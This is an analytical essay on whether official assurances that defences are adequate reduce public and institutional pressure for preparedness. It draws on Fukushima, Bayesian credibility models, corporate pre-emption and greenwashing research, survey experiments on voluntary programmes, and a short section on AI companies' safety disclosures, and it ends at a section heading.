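# Whether official reassurance about defences reduces pressure for preparedness

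## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Before 2011, Japanese nuclear regulators and power companies said publicly that, from an engineering viewpoint, a severe accident could not happen, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A comparison of U.S. and Japanese regulatory requirements* (2013). In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) concluded that a widespread assumption of safety had left the country unprepared.

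Official reassurance is a public statement, by a government or the organisation responsible for a risk, that existing defences are adequate. Critics argue that such statements reduce pressure for preparedness. Preparedness means the spending, equipment, planning, rules and training put in place before a harm occurs. Pressure means demand for more preparedness from voters, legislators, campaigners, households or an organisation's own staff.

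Critics claim that when officials call defences adequate, people's beliefs about the defences change, the new beliefs lower their demand for better defences, and the lower demand leads to less spending or a weaker law.

The political scientist Murray Edelman gave an early version of the claim in *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), which tried to explain why groups often stay quiet while governments make business regulation that affects them. He distinguished an interest in resources, such as goods or freedom to act, from an interest in symbols which suggest that someone has suppressed a threat. A group that receives the symbol may stop asking for the resource. Edelman added, in a passage reproduced in Econlib's blog post *A must read* (2010), that such reassurance lets organised groups claim more tangible resources than they otherwise could. But he also named two other sources of political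 quiet, indifference and a sense that nothing will change. Neither requires reassurance, so a quiet public is weak evidence that anyone has reassured it.

Each step in the chain can fail on its own. People may never hear the statement, or may hear it and discount it. Much depends on credibility, which is how much listeners think the statement would have differed if the defences had been inadequate. If a company would have called its product safe whatever its tests found, a listener who knows this learns nothing about the product's safety from the announcement.

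Belief can also change without demand changing. A voter may accept that a company behaves well today and still want a law to stop it behaving badly next year. Policy, in turn, doesn't always follow demand. Benedict (2014), in *The myth of absolute safety*, notes that protests against nuclear power in Japan have continued since the 1950s, while regional officials, labour unions and the industry kept the programme going. Conversely, a ministry may keep buying equipment long after the public has lost interest.

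The size of the effect depends on what researchers measure, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters want a stricter law. An official statement persuades 20 of those 60 that the defences are adequate, and 10 of the 20 stop wanting the law. The statement also alerts some of the other 40 voters to a danger they had not thought about, and 4 of them now want the law. Support falls from 60 to 54. A researcher who measured belief would report a large effect, and one who measured support would report a modest one. One who looked at legislation would find no effect, since 54 is still a majority.

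### Whose pressure falls

"Less pressure" means something different for each audience. Voters and legislators give less support to a bill or a budget line, and legislators hold fewer hearings and votes. Campaigners move on to another subject, or accept a company's promise in place of the law they had asked for. A company achieves pre-emption when it averts a stricter law by first taking, or claiming to take, a weaker voluntary measure.

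A household that feels safe may ask its local council for less. It may also do less itself, for example by letting its flood insurance lapse or never making an evacuation plan.

The remaining audience is the speaker's own organisation, where less pressure means that engineers stop reporting weak points and managers postpone drills and repairs. The IAEA found that before 2011 organisations in the Japanese nuclear sector, and their staff, tended not to challenge the level of safety. Reassurance can also discourage preparation by managers who don't believe it. An operator that has promised complete safety seems to contradict itself when it installs new protection, so managers may leave a known weakness alone. Benedict attributes this motive to Japanese nuclear operators, who feared losing public support if they carried out visible upgrades and drills.

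These audiences may respond differently. An assurance that calms voters may provoke campaigners, who now have a definite statement to disprove, so a finding about one audience may not hold for the others.

### The defence, the statement and trust in the speaker

Arguments about reassurance often fail to separate the defence itself, the statement about it, and trust in whoever makes the statement. In a town behind a new flood wall, residents may skip insurance because they can see the wall, because the mayor has told them it will hold, or because they trust the water authority in general and would have skipped insurance anyway. Only the mayor's statement is official reassurance. To isolate its effect, a researcher would have to compare towns that have similar walls and similar levels of trust but whose officials made different statements. The distinction also matters in practice because officials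 can easily change what they say while keeping the wall.

Writers on disasters use three established ideas that sound like the critics' claim and differ from it on exactly this point.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when one thinks someone else will bear or prevent the loss. A driver with full theft insurance may park on a riskier street. This doesn't require an announcement, because the driver only needs to know the terms of the policy. A public statement matters where it creates that expectation, as when a government promises to compensate flood victims, but such a promise is about who pays, not whether the defences are adequate.

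The levee effect is the tendency of people behind a flood defence to prepare less and build more, which raises losses if the defence fails. Suppose a river floods a plain once in 20 years on average, destroying 10 million dollars' worth of buildings each time. The expected loss is 500,000 dollars a year. A levee cuts the frequency to once in 100 years, developers move in, and the buildings behind it come to be worth 80 million dollars. The expected loss is now 800,000 dollars a year, and each disaster is much larger. The visible levee and the dry years behind it are enough to produce this result without an official statement that the land is safe, though such a statement may speed up the building.

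The preparedness paradox is that successful preparation looks wasteful afterwards, because it prevents the harm that would have shown it was needed. The term goes back at least to 1949 and came into wider use during the Covid-19 pandemic. The paradox can arise without any official statement, when nothing bad happens and people cannot see what would have happened otherwise. Officials can make it worse by citing years without a disaster as proof that existing defences are enough, or weaken it by explaining what the preparation prevented.

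All three can operate without any official statement, so evidence for any of them is not by itself evidence about reassurance. If a survey finds that people behind levees own fewer sandbags, the reason may be the levee itself rather than anything officials said about it.

### Rival explanations

More than one explanation fits a case in which officials gave assurances, the public demanded little and the defences were poor. Critics will say that the assurances caused both the low demand and the poor defences.

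Low demand for preparedness may have come before the reassurance. Officials who face no pressure can call the defences adequate at little risk, and an institution that has already decided against a measure may seek a statement to justify its decision. The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) reports that Japan's nuclear safety commission endorsed a guideline in 1990 that power companies need not plan for blackouts longer than 30 minutes, and that in 1992 its secretariat asked the companies to write out why they need not do so. If the dates show that demand fell before the statement, the statement did not cause the fall, although it may have kept demand low afterwards.

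Tight budgets may instead explain both the reassurance and the lack of preparedness. When money is short, ministers have a reason to refuse new equipment and to describe the old equipment as sufficient. In that case, the equipment would still be missing if they had said nothing. The most useful cases for ruling this out are those in which the money was available and the organisation still did not act.

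The reassurance may also be true. If the wall will hold, a household that stops buying sandbags saves money, and a legislator who turns to a neglected danger uses the time well. Lower pressure for preparedness is harmful only where the defences are inadequate, and judging whether they are requires evidence independent of the official statement. Whether the wall held is not enough evidence on its own, because a well-designed wall can fail in a freak storm and a poor one can stand through decades of mild weather.

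### How AI companies report on their own safety

The same questions now apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what the public knows about the safety of these models comes from two kinds of document that the companies publish.

A system card is a developer's own report on a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards, published with its release. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes an index of 30 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. Developers had published agent-specific system cards for only four of them and disclosed no internal safety results for 25. A card that reports a dangerous capability and an unreliable safeguard may increase pressure for preparedness rather than reduce it, so a researcher has to read what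 each card concludes before counting it as a statement of adequacy.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Unlike a system card, which reports on a particular model, a framework sets out commitments that the company can later change. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index*, a set of grades published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The index is only partly independent of the companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the seven outside reviewers relied largely on public policies, research and company disclosures, along with a survey that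 five of the nine companies answered.

A company's general claim that it has tested its model is much less informative than a specific result. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for specific results for 857 models from nine Chinese developers, as The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* (2026) reported. It counted only results it could match to a named model and found them for 31 releases, nine of which had them at or before launch. The companies could have run other tests in private, so the count measures what outsiders can check and is little evidence of how safe the models are.

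Third-party evaluation means that a body outside a company tests the company's models or safety practices. Some authors use the term more narrowly. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reserves it for more independent people, such as journalists and outside researchers who report flaws they find. The talk puts the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI's own network of outside testers in a middle category, "second party".

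Independence makes test results more credible because listeners have a reason to believe a good result from an outside tester who is free to publish a bad one. They lose that reason if the developer controls publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a clause allowing a developer to withdraw from publication can keep adverse findings from the public, who may learn only that a review took place. Independence also does not make up for weak methods. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports open questions about both the science of these tests and the independence of the people who run them.

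### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show when a well-informed listener ought to want less protection after hearing a statement. They provide a standard for judging whether lower pressure is justified, but they are not evidence of how people actually respond.

The cleanest method for establishing those facts is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly give respondents different information so that they can attribute differences in the answers to that information. Random assignment rules out the rival explanations about timing and budgets, since neither can determine who reads which text. The experiment shows whether a statement changes belief and whether it changes stated support for a law. It does not by itself prove that the change in belief caused the change in support, because the researchers assigned the statement, not the belief. Respondents also answer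 within minutes of reading the text, and their views may change by the next election, after they have heard from rival politicians and campaigners.

Household surveys come closer to ordinary life. Researchers can ask people what they have bought, stored or planned, and compare the answers with how well defended their homes are and how much they trust the authorities. But defences, official reassurance and trust usually occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Causation may also run the other way, since a family that has raised its house on stilts has good reason to feel safe.

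Government archives can show what ministers knew when they gave an assurance, what they said in private, and whether a budget decision came before or after it. This makes them the best source on how demand for preparedness affects spending, which experiments can hardly test. They contain much less evidence of what the public believed, particularly before regular opinion polls, and historians cannot observe what would have happened in the same country if the minister had said something else.

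A disaster inquiry may obtain internal documents from the organisation that gave the reassurance and question its staff. But inquiries open after something has gone wrong, not after an assurance turns out to be correct, so a collection of inquiry reports will make reassurance look more dangerous than it is. Inquiries also struggle to establish what would have happened otherwise. After listing the differences between American and Japanese rules, NRC staff cautioned against inferring that the American rules would have completely prevented the Fukushima accident.

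Researchers can study AI companies as events unfold, comparing a company's statements with opinion polls and the progress of bills each month, before the outcome is known. But new models, accidents, lobbying and elections all arrive in the same months, and there is no comparison group of legislatures that were not exposed to the companies' statements. If a bill fails after a run of confident system cards, that is equally consistent with the critics' claim and with a legislature that was never going to pass it.

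## Theory: when a statement of adequacy should lower demand for more

People who ask for less protection after an official assurance may be reasoning correctly if the speaker is credible enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how credible the speaker has to be.

### A listener who weighs the assurance

Let p be the listener's estimate, before anyone speaks, of the chance that the defences are inadequate. Let r be the chance that a speaker whose defences are inadequate calls them adequate anyway, so that a lower r means a more credible speaker. Assume for simplicity that a speaker with sound defences always calls them adequate. After the assurance, the chance that the defences are inadequate is:

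pr / (pr + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance of hearing a false assurance, and the denominator is the chance of hearing any assurance, true or false.

In a hypothetical example, 30 of 100 towns have inadequate flood walls (p = 0.3), and no town knows whether its own wall is adequate. Extra preparation costs a town 10 and saves it 50 if its wall is inadequate, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an inadequate wall is above 0.20. Before any official statement, every town should prepare because that chance is 0.3.

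| r | Towns that hear a false assurance | Chance of an inadequate wall after an assurance | Should an assured town prepare? | Savings minus spending, all 100 towns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.30 | Yes | 500 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.18 | No | 600 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.04 | No | 1,080 |

Suppose 30 of 100 towns are badly defended, and a share r of those 30 are told that their defences are adequate, as are all 70 well-defended towns. At r = 1 every town hears the same assurance, so a town learns nothing from it and should still prepare. At r = 0.5, 15 of the badly defended towns hear the truth and prepare, while the other 15 are among the 85 towns that hear an assurance. An assured town then has a 15 in 85 chance of having an inadequate wall, which is too low to justify the cost of preparing. An assured town should prepare only when r is above 0.58.

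An honest assurance therefore rightly lowers spending. When r is 0.1, only the 27 towns that hear about a weakness prepare, so total spending falls from 1,000 to 270. The towns as a group are 580 better off than if all of them had prepared, although three still have a bad wall, a false assurance and no preparations. If one of those three flooded, an inquiry would find everything that critics of reassurance describe, even though the group gained by believing its officials.

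The harm comes when listeners underestimate r. Suppose the towns believe r is 0.1 when it is 1. All 100 hear an assurance, none prepares, and they lose the 500 they would have gained by ignoring their officials. The mistake matters only if it moves listeners across the switching point. Towns that believe r is 0.1 when it is 0.5 are too confident about their walls, but they would make the same decision with the right figure. Too much suspicion also does harm. If officials are honest but the towns assume they would give an assurance whether or not it was true, all 100 prepare and the group forgoes the 580.

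Officials who want to keep spending down could exploit even listeners who know r exactly. They could design an inspection that misses just under 58 percent of the inadequate walls and publish whatever it finds. About 87 towns would then correctly decide not to prepare, although everyone knows that 30 towns have inadequate walls. The towns would be almost exactly as well off as if they had ignored the inspection.

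This only works if the officials cannot change the results afterwards. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a central bank whose report is good three quarters of the time when conditions are good and one quarter of the time when they are bad. If the bank is fully credible, meaning it must stick to the official report, a company invests 2 after a good report and 1 after a bad one. A less credible bank's messages are less persuasive.

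In practice listeners have to estimate r, most naturally by collecting cases in which defences turned out to be inadequate and counting how often the speaker had called them adequate. Disasters are rare, so there may be few cases to count. Estimating r is harder still when the speaker is a frontier AI developer because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, these developers define what safety means, judge whether they meet their own standards and interpret the results. An outside auditor could help by reporting failures that the developer would have left out.

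The size of the possible loss also matters, so an assurance that justifies doing nothing about minor floods may be far too weak for a catastrophe. If preparation still costs 10 but saves 500, it pays whenever the chance of inadequacy is above 0.02. Even the assurance from the honest officials in the example leaves a chance of 0.04, so it no longer justifies skipping preparation. To justify that, the officials would have to give a false assurance for fewer than one in 20 inadequate walls.

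Researchers can test whether people behave like this listener. If they do, the same assurance should lower demand more when the speaker has a record of admitting faults. Repeating it without new evidence should have no further effect, and demand should fall less where the possible loss is larger. If demand falls by the same amount whoever speaks, listeners are responding to the words alone, and a false assurance will work as well as a true one.

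### Voluntary measures that avert a law

An assurance often comes with a new voluntary measure, which may be meant to pre-empt political action. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Consumers in their model find political action burdensome, so companies can deter them from it by adopting voluntary restraints.

Suppose a strict law is worth 100 to the public, and getting it passed takes time, money and political effort worth 60. Without any voluntary measure, people campaign for the law and end up with 40. Now suppose a company voluntarily adopts a measure worth 41. The law would add only 59, which is less than the 60 needed to pass it, so people don't campaign and end up with 41 instead of 40.

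The public gains slightly, because the measure can stop the campaign only if it is worth more than 40, which is what the law would have been worth to people after they had paid for it. Whatever the numbers, pre-emption cannot make the public worse off as long as the public judges the measure correctly, bears all the costs and receives all the benefits.

That changes if the company exaggerates, for example by claiming that the measure is worth 41 when it is worth 10. People who believe the claim think the law would add 59, so they give up, although it would really add 90. They end up with 10 instead of 40.

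If people think the measure might be worth only 10, they have to be about 97 percent sure that it is worth 41 before they drop the campaign, so a little doubt is enough to keep them campaigning. If the company says the measure is worth 80, people need to be only about 43 percent sure that this is true. The company therefore has a reason to exaggerate a lot rather than a little, unless the larger claim makes people more suspicious.

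Pre-emption can also do harm when the company's claim is true at the time, because a company can drop a voluntary measure more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. If the benefits in the example are spread evenly over ten years, the law is worth 10 a year and the measure 4.1. If the company abandons the measure after five years, the law is worth only 50 for the years that remain, less than the 60 it takes to pass. People therefore never get the law, and they finish with 20.5 instead of 40. The calculation also leaves out people who would benefit from the law but have no part in the campaign, such as those in other countries, and a measure that satisfies the campaigners may do nothing for them.

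Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett compared their model with data on releases of toxic chemicals. They used growth in conservation group membership as a sign that the threat of regulation had increased, and found that companies responded by reducing their releases. This supports the first half of the argument, that companies act when they feel threatened, but doesn't establish that their action prevented any law.

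Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, added time to the problem. They modelled regulators, companies and activists who can organise boycotts, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. The effect of activism depends on whether there is an active regulator. Without one, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end a boycott, which benefits activists and harms companies. If a regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to pre-empt public rules, and activists lose while companies gain. Egorov and Harstad consider their predictions consistent with there being more activism and self-regulation in the United States and more public regulation in Europe, though the two regions differ in many other ways that could explain the pattern.

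If pre-emption is at work, support for a law should fall after a company announces a voluntary measure, and it should fall most among people who believe the measure is strong. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on this with voters, activists and government officials. Support should also recover if someone shows the measure is weaker than the company claimed. Such a recovery would help distinguish pre-emption from a simple loss of interest, which new facts about the measure would be less likely to reverse.

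### Misleading without lying

A company can exaggerate its safety without saying anything false. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, examined selective disclosure, in which a company publishes good news about its environmental or social performance and withholds the bad. They give the example of a voluntary programme in which American electricity companies reported their greenhouse gas emissions to the Department of Energy. The companies could report on individual projects without disclosing their total emissions. Between 1995 and 2003, participants reported reductions while their actual emissions rose. Companies outside the programme cut theirs over the same period.

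Their model has a company with two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The manager may or may not know the results when he reports. He can leave out a result but cannot lie about one. If he reports a success and doesn't account for the other activity, an activist may investigate, and the company pays a penalty if the activist proves that the manager hid a failure.

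Suppose, to illustrate the manager's decision, that a success adds 100 to the company's market value and a failure adds nothing. Each of two activities has an 80 percent chance of success, and the manager has an even chance of knowing each result. He knows that one succeeded and the other failed. If he reports both results, investors value the two activities at 100. If he reports only the success, they value them at about 167, even when they expect companies in his position to hide failures, because he may not know the other result. If he reports neither, they value them at about 127, for the same reason.

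With no penalty, he reports only the success. If the expected penalty is 100, selective reporting is worse for him than silence, so he says nothing. The threat of an audit therefore prevents the misleading report, but it also keeps the good news from being reported.

If the manager is better informed, with a 90 percent chance of knowing each result, investors doubt that he is silent out of ignorance. They value a silent company at about 57, so he does better to report both results. Lyon and Maxwell concluded more generally that heavier penalties reduce selective disclosure, but make companies with good prospects and poor internal information more likely to stay silent. Companies with poor prospects and good internal information disclose more.

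The activist in the model has to investigate before the final results are public. Everyone can later see that an activity failed, but the failure alone doesn't show whether the manager knew about it when he made his report. Similarly, an accident can show that a defence was inadequate without showing that the people who praised it knew it was.

Some evidence suggests that scrutiny affects what companies publish. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study which found that major oil companies, on average, doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. These longer sections could still have been selective, however. Work in Progress' *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) describes a more direct measure. Researchers counted disclosure as selective when a company revealed many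 relatively unimportant indicators and left out the more important ones. They identified scrutiny from civil society and the spread of global norms of transparency as key influences on how selective companies were. Their sample covered thousands of companies headquartered in 46 countries from 2005 to 2008, according to a summary by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2016).

Under the model, more scrutiny should reduce partial reports and increase both complete reports and silence, so total disclosure could rise or fall. Anyone testing the model should therefore count the three separately.

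### When voluntary action increases demand

*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) predicts the opposite of the pre-emption model. In it, a government knows how much damage a dirty technology does but not how much the clean alternative would cost. The government would require the clean technology if it were cheap, but thinks it probably isn't. One company can use the clean technology more cheaply than its rival. By adopting it before the law requires it, the company shows the government that compliance is affordable, and the government responds with a stricter law.

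The company wants this law because it hurts the rival more. In one of Denicolò's numerical examples, scaled so that each company earns 100 without the law, the company with the advantage earns about 156 under the law if the clean technology is cheap, while its rival earns 25. If the technology is expensive, the company with the advantage still earns about 127.

The company would gain from the law whether compliance was cheap or expensive, so the government should ignore a mere announcement that it is cheap. The company would say the same in either case, just as the least credible officials in the flood example would praise any wall. Early adoption is more convincing because it costs more when the technology is expensive. In the example, adopting expensive technology early would cut the company's profit from 100 to about 56. The company could recover the loss only if the period after the law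 counted for at least 1.65 times as much as the period before it. If the company values the future that highly, it may bluff, and the government may pass a law that does more harm than good.

In Denicolò's model, the government learns only about cost. Outside the model, voluntary action might also persuade legislators that a danger is real, since companies don't usually spend money on dangers they consider imaginary.

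Both effects can occur at once. In the earlier example, the law is worth 100 and costs 60 to pass, and the voluntary measure is worth 41. Suppose the measure also convinces some of the law's opponents that compliance is affordable, so that passing the law now costs only 50. The law still adds 59, so people campaign for it and end up with 50 after the cost of the campaign. The measure has made the law less necessary, but it has also lowered the cost of passing it enough to keep the campaign worthwhile. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* describes the resulting dilemma for companies with low compliance costs. If they do little, they blend in with the rest of the industry but reduce the risk of regulation only somewhat. If they do a lot, they reduce the risk further but may reveal that compliance is cheap for them.

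Denicolò suggests distinguishing signalling from pre-emption by checking whether a stricter law follows the voluntary action and whether the company lobbies for it. He gives the example of the oil company Arco, which developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s. California's air regulator introduced stricter petrol rules in 1992, and Arco supported them while the industry's association strongly opposed them. The chemical company DuPont, which held patents on substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), similarly broke with other CFC makers in the mid-1980s and lobbied for tighter limits on the chemicals.

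A company's lobbying is a better guide to its motives than whether a law followed its voluntary measure. A law may follow even if the company was trying to pre-empt it, because the attempt failed or only weakened the law. But a company trying to avoid a law has no reason to campaign for it. The Arco and DuPont cases also involved expensive new products that a regulator could examine. A company that merely states that its existing safeguards are adequate has spent nothing to back the claim, so Denicolò's argument gives legislators no reason to conclude that a stricter rule would be cheap.

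### What an assurance costs the speaker

The models so far describe how an assurance affects other people. It can also discourage the organisation that gives it from doing more, as in Benedict's account of Japanese nuclear operators that feared visible upgrades would reduce public support. Opponents of new spending can also cite the assurance against the organisation.

Suppose an operator's engineers privately estimate a 0.4 chance that a flood wall is inadequate. An upgrade costs 10 and would save 50 if the wall is inadequate, so the expected saving is 20 and the operator should upgrade. If the operator has already told the public that the wall is safe, it may also expect an upgrade to cause harm equivalent to 15 through lost trust and awkward questions. The total of 25 then exceeds the expected saving, so the operator does not upgrade, whether or not the public believed the assurance.

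Lyon and Maxwell offer some support for the idea that being contradicted harms whoever made the claim. They observe that activists react more angrily to companies that claim to be virtuous and turn out not to be than to companies that never claimed it. BP often publicised its efforts against global warming, and activists denounced it at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg. Exxon, one of the loudest sceptics about climate change, attracted less attention. This evidence is suggestive at most, because it compares two companies and concerns their environmental image rather than the adequacy of a defence.

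In their model, managers also have no incentive to install a better system for monitoring environmental performance. Such a system makes a company more likely to discover a failure, and investors who know about the system become more suspicious when the company is silent. Lyon and Maxwell acknowledge that they leave out the ordinary benefits of these systems, such as better internal control. But they cite a study that found many American companies declined to adopt ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. An organisation that has promised safety could have a similar reason to avoid an inspection that might prove it wrong.

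Speakers can avoid some of the damage of contradicting an earlier assurance. A ministry can say that its defences were adequate last year and that the threat has since grown. A new director can disown a predecessor's assurance more easily than the predecessor could. If fear of contradicting themselves holds organisations back, we should expect them to request better defences more often after changes of leadership and after outside events that they can use as an excuse. We should also expect them to delay visible upgrades longer than equally useful ones that outsiders would not notice. The most direct evidence would be an internal document in which managers reject a repair because of what they have already told the public.

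## Experiments: do voluntary safety measures reduce support for regulation?

If voluntary measures avert laws in the way the pre-emption model predicts, people who learn about such a measure should want the law less. Researchers have tested this mainly with environmental rules. They tell participants about a voluntary measure, ask whether the government should impose something stricter, and compare the answers with those of people who read nothing about the measure or with the same participants' earlier answers. Support for regulation fell clearly in some experiments, barely changed in others and occasionally rose.

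### Voters, activists and officials

Much of the later work responds to *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, in which Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz of Stanford University ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Participants first read the arguments for and against a strict rule and said whether the government should adopt it. Five of the six rules used would have banned genetically modified foods, neonicotinoid insecticides (which critics blame for killing bees), plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink, wind turbines in places where birds might be at risk, and the sale of bluefin tuna. The sixth would have required all new cars to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020.

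Participants then read about a voluntary programme and gave their opinion of the strict rule again. The programmes varied in breadth (whether all the companies in an industry took part or only half) and depth (how much they promised). In the plastics version, companies promised containers with at least 70 percent recycled content in the deep programme and 30 percent in the shallow one. The researchers then changed the breadth, kept the depth the same, and asked participants for their opinion a third time. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100.

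The first group of activists was 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, who completed the survey in late 2013. For the second group, the researchers emailed 10,710 people who had signed an online petition about climate change, and 16 percent clicked through. People who answer such emails are probably more committed than the average signatory. The researchers weighted the general-public sample to match the American population by gender, age, education, race and party.

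Modest programmes reduced support for the strict rule in all three groups, and the reduction was largest when every company joined. The supplement to *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* gives detailed figures for the officials, each of whom considered three of the six rules:

| Voluntary programme | Change in support, first programme shown for each rule | Change in support, very first programme shown |
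|---|---|---|
| All companies, deep | −12 | −9 |
| All companies, shallow | −8 | −9 |
| Half of companies, deep | −2 | −4 |
| Half of companies, shallow | −1 | −4 |

The right-hand column is the cleaner test because it uses only answers officials gave before seeing any other programme. There, support fell by 9 points if all companies took part and by 4 points if half did, and the programme's depth made no difference.

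A second sample of officials read about programmes that varied across five levels of participation. Counting only the first programme each official saw for each rule, support fell by 4 points when half the companies took part, by 8 points when 95 percent did, and by 14 points when all did. The increase from 95 percent to full participation accounted for 6 of the 14 points.

Changes of this size could have large political effects. In simulations reported by Malhotra (2019), supporters of regulation won in 68 percent of cases if companies did nothing, 16 percent if all companies adopted a shallow programme, and 4 percent if all adopted a deep one. Such a large swing is possible when many contests are close. In a hypothetical set of ten votes, support for a law ranges from 44 to 63 percent and is above half in seven. If support drops by 10 points in each, only the vote that began at 63 percent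 still passes. However, the simulations assume that opinion decides the outcome, a separate step in the critics' argument that these experiments did not test.

### Why breadth mattered more than depth

The officials' reaction is hard to explain by how much good each programme would do. When the researchers designed the plastics question, major companies such as Coca-Cola were using about 10 percent recycled material. The industry average would rise to 30 percent if every company went to 30 percent, and to 40 percent if half of the industry went to 70 percent and the other half stayed at 10. Yet across the six rules, support fell by 8 points for shallow programmes that included every company and by only 2 points for deep programmes that included half.

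Malhotra suggests that a programme with full participation looks like a true substitute for a law. A law binds every company, while even a programme that covers 95 percent of an industry leaves some out. This would explain the jump between 95 and 100 percent. The reasoning is sound for dangers where one careless company can cause a disaster, because the worst company's standard then matters more than the industry average. It is less reasonable for plastic waste, where a large improvement by half the industry can make up for inaction by the rest.

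The wording of the questions may also have made breadth easier to judge than depth. In the version with half the companies, participants read that the other companies would do nothing, which made the programme's weakness hard to miss. Those who read about 30 percent recycled content did not learn what companies were already doing or that 70 percent might be possible, and most people don't know whether 30 percent is a lot. Each participant also saw both levels of breadth but only one level of depth for a given rule, which made the contrast in breadth more obvious.

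Officials in the first sample reduced their support for regulation by 2 or 3 points when they read first about a programme covering half the industry, but not at all when they read about it after one covering the full industry. Seeing the broader programme first therefore made the narrow one look a little worse. This contrast cannot explain the whole difference between broad and narrow programmes, since breadth still mattered for the first programme officials saw.

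Malhotra concludes that greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental virtue, may work if a whole industry does it. But most of the shallow programmes in the experiment had some substance. The shallow promise on tuna would have kept fishing companies out of 20 percent of the waters where bluefin live, at a time when only 2 or 3 percent of the world's oceans had protection from tuna fishing. The programme with the least substance was free training for farmers in how to apply neonicotinoids safely, because the products already had to carry labels with instructions for protecting bees. When the researchers repeated that part of the experiment with 2,016 Americans in 2018, the training alone reduced support for a ban about as much as a much stronger promise not to sell the chemicals to farmers whose crops attract bees. This result supports Malhotra's conclusion, at least for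 a subject few people know much about.

### Hypothetical programmes and repeated questions

Asking the same people twice can distort the answers. Participants may guess that the researchers expect them to change their minds, or they may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers tested for this with programmes on neonicotinoids and, with another 2,012 people, on bluefin tuna. They asked some participants for their opinion before and after reading about a programme, and others only afterwards. The programmes had nearly the same effect in both groups, so asking twice probably did not produce the original result.

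The hypothetical wording is a more serious limitation. Participants read "suppose that all tuna fishing companies voluntarily agree" to stop fishing in certain waters, and then said what the government should do "if" the companies took these steps. The question told them to assume that the companies would keep their word, so they had no reason to doubt it. In the flood example, this is like asking residents whether they would still want sandbags if the wall had been strengthened. Their answers would show how a real improvement affects demand for sandbags, but not how demand responds to a mayor who claims to have made the improvement and may be lying.

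Participants also answered before any campaigner or rival politician could challenge the promise, so the measured drop is probably larger than a similar promise would produce in public debate, unless the company repeats its message so often that people don't notice the challenges.

### Tests with real companies

In *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two experiments on more than 2,800 people chosen to represent the American population. ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a label for companies' efforts beyond profit. The experiments used large companies' actual promises instead of hypothetical ones.

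In the first experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. The researchers then measured support for a bottle bill, a law that makes buyers pay a deposit, refunded when they return the bottle. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support. Some participants also read that Coca-Cola supported the bill or that it opposed it (the company had taken both positions, in different places). The pledges improved participants' views of the company's morality and credibility, but did not make its opinion of the bill more persuasive.

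The second experiment gave voluntary action a better chance of changing people's minds. Kim and colleagues chose neonicotinoids because few people have fixed opinions about them and because the Stanford team had found its largest effect there. Some participants read real publicity about Walmart's efforts to protect bees, along with praise from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone read arguments against regulation, so that they would feel comfortable opposing it. Support for regulation still rose, by about 3 points out of 100 compared with people who had not read about Walmart, and by about 5 points when the researchers compared the same people's answers before and after.

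Answers to the follow-up questions suggest a reason for such a small change. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, and those who thought so tended to support regulation less. But people who read about Walmart were also less likely to think that it would oppose a new rule, and those who expected less opposition tended to support regulation more. The two effects may have largely cancelled out. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Kim and colleagues did not randomly assign these beliefs. The second effect resembles Denicolò's signalling model, in which voluntary action shows a government that compliance is affordable, although Kim and colleagues studied ordinary citizens.

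Kim and colleagues also repeated the Stanford experiment, with the whole industry taking part in the voluntary measures. Support for regulation did not fall significantly in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, it fell by less than 2 points, and the result was only marginally significant.

Dana and Nadler (2019) found earlier, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, that company announcements can raise support for a law. They asked people whether they would support laws making practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs compulsory. An announcement might persuade people that companies were dealing with the problem, or it might alert them to a problem they had not considered worth regulating. The results fit the second explanation better, though the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues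 describe a study of individual companies' commitments, evidently this one, as finding a moderate increase in support that was clearest among conservatives. That makes sense if conservatives tend to discount environmental groups and take the same message more seriously from a business.

### Credible promises and accusations of greenwashing

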